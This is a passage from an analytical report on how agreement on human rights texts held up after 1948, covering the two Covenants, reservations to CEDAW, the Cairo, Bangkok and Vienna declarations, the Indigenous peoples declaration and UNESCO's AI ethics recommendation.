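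The Declaration also looks more widely shared if Latin America is treated as separate from the West. Waltz's case for the influence of small states is strongest on social and economic rights, which came largely from countries with mostly Catholic populations and constitutions in a European legal tradition. Humphrey seems to have counted his Latin American sources as part of the democratic West. If they are counted that way, the main evidence of non-Western influence on the wording is the work of Mehta, Chang, Ikramullah and a few others.

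The minutes can't settle every question of authorship. Equitas' *Happy 75th Birthday Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (2024) quotes one of the chief architects as saying that the full story of how each provision arose can never be told. But the minutes do indicate that delegates from many countries changed what the Declaration protects, while its form as a list of individual rights was largely fixed before most of them could vote. Chang had seen this early. Roosevelt recalled him saying that the Declaration should reflect more than Western ideas and suggesting that the Secretariat spend a few months studying Confucianism, but Humphrey wrote his draft without that study.

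## How agreement on human rights texts held up after 1948

The UN planned to follow the Universal Declaration with a treaty binding on the governments that joined it, and drafting it reopened several of the disputes of 1948.

### One declaration, two treaties

Western governments argued that a court can enforce a ban on torture but not a right to housing, which costs money. Communist states and many poorer ones wanted both kinds of right in a single treaty. In 1952 the General Assembly decided to write two. It adopted the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights in December 1966, and both came into force in 1976.

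A state that joins the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has to respect and ensure the rights in it from the start, while one that joins the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights promises to take steps towards its rights as far as its resources allow. Having two covenants also lets governments join only one. The United States joined the civil Covenant in 1992 but has never joined the economic one, while China joined the economic Covenant in 2001 and has signed but not ratified the civil one. Both governments can still praise the Universal Declaration, which contains both sets of rights.

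No state voted against either Covenant. On the same day, the Assembly voted on an optional protocol that would let individuals complain to a committee of experts if their government violated their civil rights. The civil Covenant received 106 votes, but the protocol received 66, with two against and 38 abstentions. Many governments accepted the rights but did not want outsiders deciding how they applied.

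The wording on religion also changed between the Declaration and the Covenant. The Declaration protects the freedom to "change" one's religion, and Saudi Arabia objected to that word again when the Third Committee reached the Covenant's article in 1960. The committee settled on the freedom "to have or to adopt" a religion of one's choice. A government could read this as protecting converts or as protecting only people who keep the faith they were born into. That left the decision to the experts who monitor the Covenant, and in 1993 they decided that it covers replacing one religion with another.

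The civil Covenant keeps equal rights for husband and wife but drops the Declaration's phrase ruling out limits on marriage based on race, nationality or religion. Egypt had objected to the religious part of that phrase in 1948. A Muslim woman who wants to marry a Christian can still appeal to the Covenant's general ban on religious discrimination, but its marriage article does not explicitly rule out religious limits.

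### What newly independent states added

By the end of 1966 the UN had 122 members, more than twice as many as in 1948, mostly because colonies had become independent. The historian Steven Jensen argues in *The Making of International Human Rights* (2016) that universal human rights had their breakthrough in the 1960s, and that Jamaica, Liberia, Ghana and the Philippines led it. Other historians have concentrated on the 1940s and 1970s and given most of the credit to the West.

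These states made race their first priority. In 1965 the Assembly adopted a convention against racial discrimination with its own monitoring committee. Jensen argues that this prepared the way for the Covenants, whose drafting had dragged on since the 1940s. Jamaica, independent only since 1962, also proposed that the UN make 1968 an International Year for Human Rights.

This is good evidence against the claim that non-Western governments merely put up with a Western idea, because they chose to strengthen it when they had the votes to weaken it. But it is evidence only about governments. Ghana had become a one-party state by 1964, and its diplomats could support rights at the UN that Ghanaians didn't have.

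Both Covenants also begin with a right that the Universal Declaration lacks: "All peoples have the right of self-determination." In 1952, Asian, Arab and Latin American states, with Soviet support, won a decision to include it despite opposition from the colonial powers. Most African colonies were not yet independent, but self-determination became their main claim. The right also departs from the Declaration's focus on individuals, because it belongs to a people as a whole.

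Governments then disagreed about who counts as a people. When India joined the Covenants in 1979, it declared that the right to self-determination applied "only to the peoples under foreign domination" and not to a section of an independent nation. France, West Germany and the Netherlands objected. India had supported this right against European empires, but it didn't want Kashmiris or Nagas to claim it against India.

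### Reservations to the women's convention

India's declaration worked much like a reservation, which is a formal statement a state makes when joining a treaty to say it does not accept part of it. Reservations are useful evidence because they record disagreement that a vote or signature does not show.

The Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, is one of the treaties with the most reservations. It has 189 member states (UN Geneva, 2025). De Pauw (2013), in *Women's rights*, examined every reservation up to 2012 and found that 72 of the 187 members at the time had made at least one.

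Some reservations matter little. Article 29 sends disputes between states to arbitration and expressly allows governments to opt out. Others concern the heart of the treaty. Article 2 requires states to end discrimination in their laws, Article 9 gives women equal rights over nationality, including their children's, and Article 16 covers marriage and the family. De Pauw compared the convention's first decade with its most recent one:

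| | Joined 1980–1990 | Joined 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| States joining | 100 | 20 |
| Made any reservation | 38 | 10 |
| Reserved more than the arbitration clause | 23 | 9 |
| Reserved Article 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Made a general reservation to the whole treaty | 8 | 3 |

The share of new members with a reservation about something other than arbitration rose from 23% to 45%. The states that joined late had stayed out for 20 years, often because they disagreed with more of the treaty, so the rise doesn't mean that support for women's equality was falling. As membership became nearly universal, the convention gained members by allowing weaker commitments.

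Nine of the ten late reservations were based on national law or custom, and six of those cited Islamic law. The United Nations' *Declarations, Reservations and Objections to CEDAW* gives the wording. Bahrain accepted Article 2 "within the bounds of the provisions of the Islamic Shariah". Bangladesh refused to be bound by Article 2, saying that it conflicted with Sharia law based on the Koran and the Sunna, the example of the Prophet. Morocco's *Reservations and Declarations* cited Islamic law and the rules of succession to its throne. Lesotho, a mostly Christian country, made an exception for its throne and chieftainships. France and the United Kingdom also had reservations, so reservations were not limited to Muslim states.

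General reservations make it hardest for other governments to know what a state has agreed to. Saudi Arabia declared that it had no obligation to observe any term that contradicts Islamic law. Norway objected to a similar reservation by Libya, pointing out that states interpret and apply religious law differently. Other governments therefore couldn't work out from the reservation what Libya had agreed to.

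The convention forbids reservations that are incompatible with its "object and purpose", but doesn't say who decides. During the drafting, Denmark suggested copying the rule in the racial discrimination convention, under which a reservation fails if two-thirds of the members object. That rule would have made no difference, because 125 of the 187 states would have had to object, and only 24 had ever objected to any reservation. Those states were also inconsistent. Belgium objected to reservations by Brunei, Oman and Kuwait but not to very similar ones.

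By 2012, 15 states had withdrawn all their reservations and another 25 had withdrawn or changed part of theirs. Close to two-thirds of the reservations from the 1980s had been withdrawn or changed. This seems to show governments coming to accept the norm, as Rawls hoped, although several of the withdrawals came from communist or formerly communist states that had reserved only the arbitration clause. Only three states had changed their reservations to Article 2. Malaysia and the Cook Islands withdrew reservations to one paragraph, and Lesotho narrowed its own.

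Governments are also more likely to withdraw reservations when many other states have objected or when a UN committee is reviewing their record, perhaps to protect their reputation. Some keep their reservations despite such pressure. Niger's government had accepted 19 recommendations to withdraw its reservations to Articles 2 and 16 but had kept them, according to a February 2025 entry in WomanStats' *Latest items for ATC-DATA-3*, from a database on the status of women. The entry says the reservations were holding up measures against the forced marriage of girls. Jordan and Lebanon still have reservations about a mother's right to pass on her nationality, according to EFI-RCSO's *Indicator 1*, part of a project that monitors women's rights around the Mediterranean.

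A state that joins the convention without reservations may disagree with it just as much as a state that enters them. Senegal joined without reservations in 1985, although its family code lets a man have up to four wives. In 1994 the convention's committee stated that polygamous marriage violates a woman's right to equality with men. The United States has never joined, although bigamy is a crime there. A developer who predicted people's views on polygyny from membership of the convention would be wrong about both countries.

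### The Cairo, Bangkok and Vienna declarations

In the early 1990s some governments tried to write their objections into their own declarations. The foreign ministers of the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted the Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam in August 1990. Asian ministers met in Bangkok from 29 March to 2 April 1993 and adopted the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), usually called the Bangkok Declaration. That June, a world conference of 171 states adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) by consensus.

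All three support human rights. They differ over what happens when a right conflicts with a local tradition:

| Declaration | Words that settle a conflict |
|---|---|
| Cairo, 1990 | Rights are "subject to the Islamic Shari'ah" |
| Bangkok, 1993 | Rights are universal, "bearing in mind the significance of national and regional particularities" |
| Vienna, 1993 | States must protect all rights "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems" |

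The Cairo text makes its articles subject to Islamic law, which is also the only source for interpreting them. Some of the articles address issues disputed in 1948. One forbids restrictions on marriage based on race, colour or nationality but leaves religion off the list, as Egypt had wanted. Another forbids exploiting people's poverty or ignorance to convert them to another religion or to atheism, which recalls the complaints about missionaries. The text declares women equal to men in dignity but does not promise them equal rights.

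The *Bangkok Declaration* is harder to classify because a government could quote whichever of two paragraphs suited its position. One stresses that human rights are universal and that nothing can justify violating them. The next says that they must be considered in light of regional differences and "various historical, cultural and religious backgrounds".

The Vienna Declaration kept almost the same words about particularities and backgrounds, but put them in a subordinate clause. States must bear these differences in mind, but they still have a duty to protect every right. Suppose a government defends a law that lets only husbands file for divorce. It could present the law as a regional particularity under either the Bangkok or the Vienna wording, but under the Vienna wording it would still have a duty to protect wives' rights.

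The Asian and Muslim governments accepted the Vienna text within months of Bangkok and three years after Cairo. They may have changed their minds, but it seems likelier that they thought the words about particularities left them enough room, since several later joined the women's convention with reservations based on Islamic law. Senegal's government had accepted the women's convention without reservations in 1985, belonged to the organisation that made rights subject to Islamic law in 1990, and took part in Vienna in 1993, so no single one of these texts can represent its view, still less the views of its citizens.

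### What governments claim and what people think

Many of the governments that spoke for their cultures at Bangkok had never faced a free election. Asian non-governmental organisations met in the same city a few days earlier and adopted their own declaration, which held that defending human rights in another country does not infringe its sovereignty. Campaigners wrote the *Asian Human Rights Charter* (1998), which HURIGHTS Osaka, a Japanese human rights centre, publishes. The charter called official theories of "Asian Values" a "thin disguise" for authoritarian rule and asserted that ordinary people in Asia were becoming more aware of their rights.

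Campaigners' views show that Asian opinion was divided, but neither campaigners nor ministers are a random sample of the public, so a claim about what most people think needs a survey.

The Cairo Declaration can be compared with one large survey. *The World's Muslims* (2013), by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, drew on about 38,000 interviews with Muslims in 39 countries. In Pakistan, 84% of Muslims wanted Islamic law to be the official law of the country, compared with 12% in Turkey. The Cairo text was therefore close to what most Muslims wanted in Pakistan but far from what most wanted in Turkey, although both governments belonged to the organisation of Muslim states that issued it.

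The survey also covered polygamy, which is close to this report's example. In Senegal, 86% of Muslims considered it morally acceptable, compared with 4% in Bosnia. Governments did not simply invent the objection to a universal rule on this subject. But people can accept a custom and still want a chatbot to mention its drawbacks, and the figures don't separate husbands from wives.

Pakistan's results on religion show that people can agree on a general idea but disagree sharply about a specific case. Three-quarters of Pakistani Muslims thought non-Muslims in their country were very free to practise their religion, and 96% of those called this a good thing. Yet among Pakistani Muslims who wanted Islamic law, 76% favoured the death penalty for people who leave Islam. Asking only the first question would have suggested overwhelming support for religious freedom. In 1948, Zafrullah Khan accepted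 the freedom to change religion on behalf of Pakistan, but these answers suggest that many Pakistanis today would not.

### The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples

Governments controlled the drafting of all the texts discussed so far, but the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples began with a working group of five independent experts, which the UN set up in 1982. Any Indigenous representative could attend and speak without the accreditation that other organisations needed, and hundreds came. The group worked on its draft from 1985 to 1993, and much of the content came from the Indigenous participants.

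Governments then negotiated the text in a second working group, which met from 1995 to 2006 and allowed Indigenous representatives to speak. After nearly ten years, the group had provisionally agreed on two of the 45 articles. The General Assembly adopted the Declaration on 13 September 2007, 22 years after drafting began.

Most of the disagreement was over three ideas. The first was self-determination. The draft applied the Covenants' wording on this right to Indigenous peoples, a use India had tried to rule out in 1979. Governments even resisted the plural "peoples", because "people" or "populations" would not imply that right. The second was land, because Indigenous peoples claimed territory they had traditionally owned, and other people now lived on much of it. The third was "free, prior and informed consent", which meant that a government should get a people's agreement before, for example,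 approving a mine on their land. Some governments feared this would amount to a veto.

African states delayed the vote in late 2006. Some were worried about secession, and others asked who counted as Indigenous in countries where nearly everyone's ancestors had lived there before colonial rule. To win their support, the sponsors added a guarantee of the territorial integrity of states and a line in the preamble about "national and regional particularities", the phrase used in the Bangkok and Vienna declarations. States thus set the final limits on the concepts that Indigenous participants had put into the draft.

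In 2007 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples by 144 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it. All four were wealthy democracies that British settlers had founded on Indigenous land. Their governments had often criticised others for putting national traditions ahead of human rights, but they objected that parts of the declaration conflicted with their own constitutions and property laws.

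All four later endorsed the Declaration: Australia in April 2009, New Zealand in April 2010, Canada in November 2010 and the United States in December 2010. In every country except Canada, a different party had come to power since the vote. This looks like a consensus that grew after people saw the norm in practice, which is the kind of stability Gabriel asks for.

But the governments also explained how they interpreted the text. Canada called it aspirational and said it did not change Canadian law. The United States understood "consent" to require meaningful consultation with tribal leaders, "but not necessarily the agreement of those leaders". An Indigenous delegate who had spent years arguing for the word "consent" would not have accepted that meaning. Canada dropped its qualifications in 2016 and passed a law in 2021 to bring its legislation into line with the Declaration.

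Letting outsiders help write the draft therefore changed its content. The text protects groups as well as individuals, and it recognises that a people may hold land collectively. Their involvement also made the negotiation much longer and the opposition more open, and it did not stop governments from reinterpreting the hardest term after agreeing to it.

### UNESCO's recommendation on AI

UNESCO began drafting an ethical text on AI in March 2020, more than 70 years after its survey on human rights, and this time it showed the wording to governments. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting of Experts* (2021) describes the negotiation. The director-general appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who wrote a first draft in about six weeks. In a public consultation from June to August, UNESCO received more than 800 online responses and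 held virtual meetings in each region.

The revised draft went to member states in September 2020, and 48 sent comments. Their representatives met online in April 2021 but got through only a small part of the text. They then spent more than 40 hours on 108 paragraphs and over 300 amendments, or about eight minutes per amendment. The chair accepted only amendments to the substance that had arrived by the deadline, and Iran lost one proposal because it was late. These rules helped to finish the text in 20 months, but they also favoured the existing wording, as in 1948.

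One non-Western idea survived the process well. A paragraph on living in interconnected societies drew on the African philosophy of ubuntu, which one of the cited scholars sums up as "I am, because we are". The United Kingdom asked where the content came from, so the draft evidently did not make the source obvious. The experts had written the idea into their draft, so governments had to argue for taking it out, whereas Chang had to ask for his Confucian idea to be added to the Universal Declaration.

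Developing countries won mentions of development in the preamble, including a reference to the UN's 1986 declaration on the right to development. Other changes narrowed the text. The drafters stopped calling access to information a right because some governments wanted to recognise only the rights in the Universal Declaration.

States also disagreed again about local tradition. One paragraph mentioned both the "precedence of human rights" and "local customs and religious traditions". Iran and Russia wanted to delete the first phrase, and Russia also wanted to delete the second. The other states considered the combination a delicate compromise and kept it. Russia also objected to "gender diversity", which it said not every country recognises, and both Russia and Iran had concerns about protecting whistle-blowers. Japan didn't want to permanently rule out legal personality for AI, and Singapore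 worried that sharing code would threaten privacy and security.

The rapporteur records several of the proposals from Iran and Russia as rejected "by consensus", even where they asked her to note their disagreement. In November 2021 all 193 member states adopted the text, according to National Technology News' *UNESCO members adopt ethical AI recommendation*. That count does not reflect the objections, nor does it include the United States, home of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had left UNESCO and took part only as an observer. At Russia's request, the preamble also specifies that states apply the text "on a voluntary basis".

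Digital Watch's *UNESCO adopts recommendation on ethics of AI* highlights the recommendation's bans on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Governments have since treated social scoring differently. The European Union's AI Act has banned it since February 2025, but only where a score leads to treatment disproportionate or unrelated to the behaviour being scored. China, which also adopted the recommendation, runs a social credit system that keeps blacklists of people who defy court judgments and can stop them from buying plane tickets. Its government could say that a blacklist is not a score, or that the system doesn't depend on AI.

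UNESCO has developed a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for particular AI systems. A country can do well on the readiness assessment by having suitable laws and institutions. To find out whether 193 governments agreed to the same ban, UNESCO would have to describe particular systems, such as the Chinese blacklists, and ask each government whether the ban covers them.
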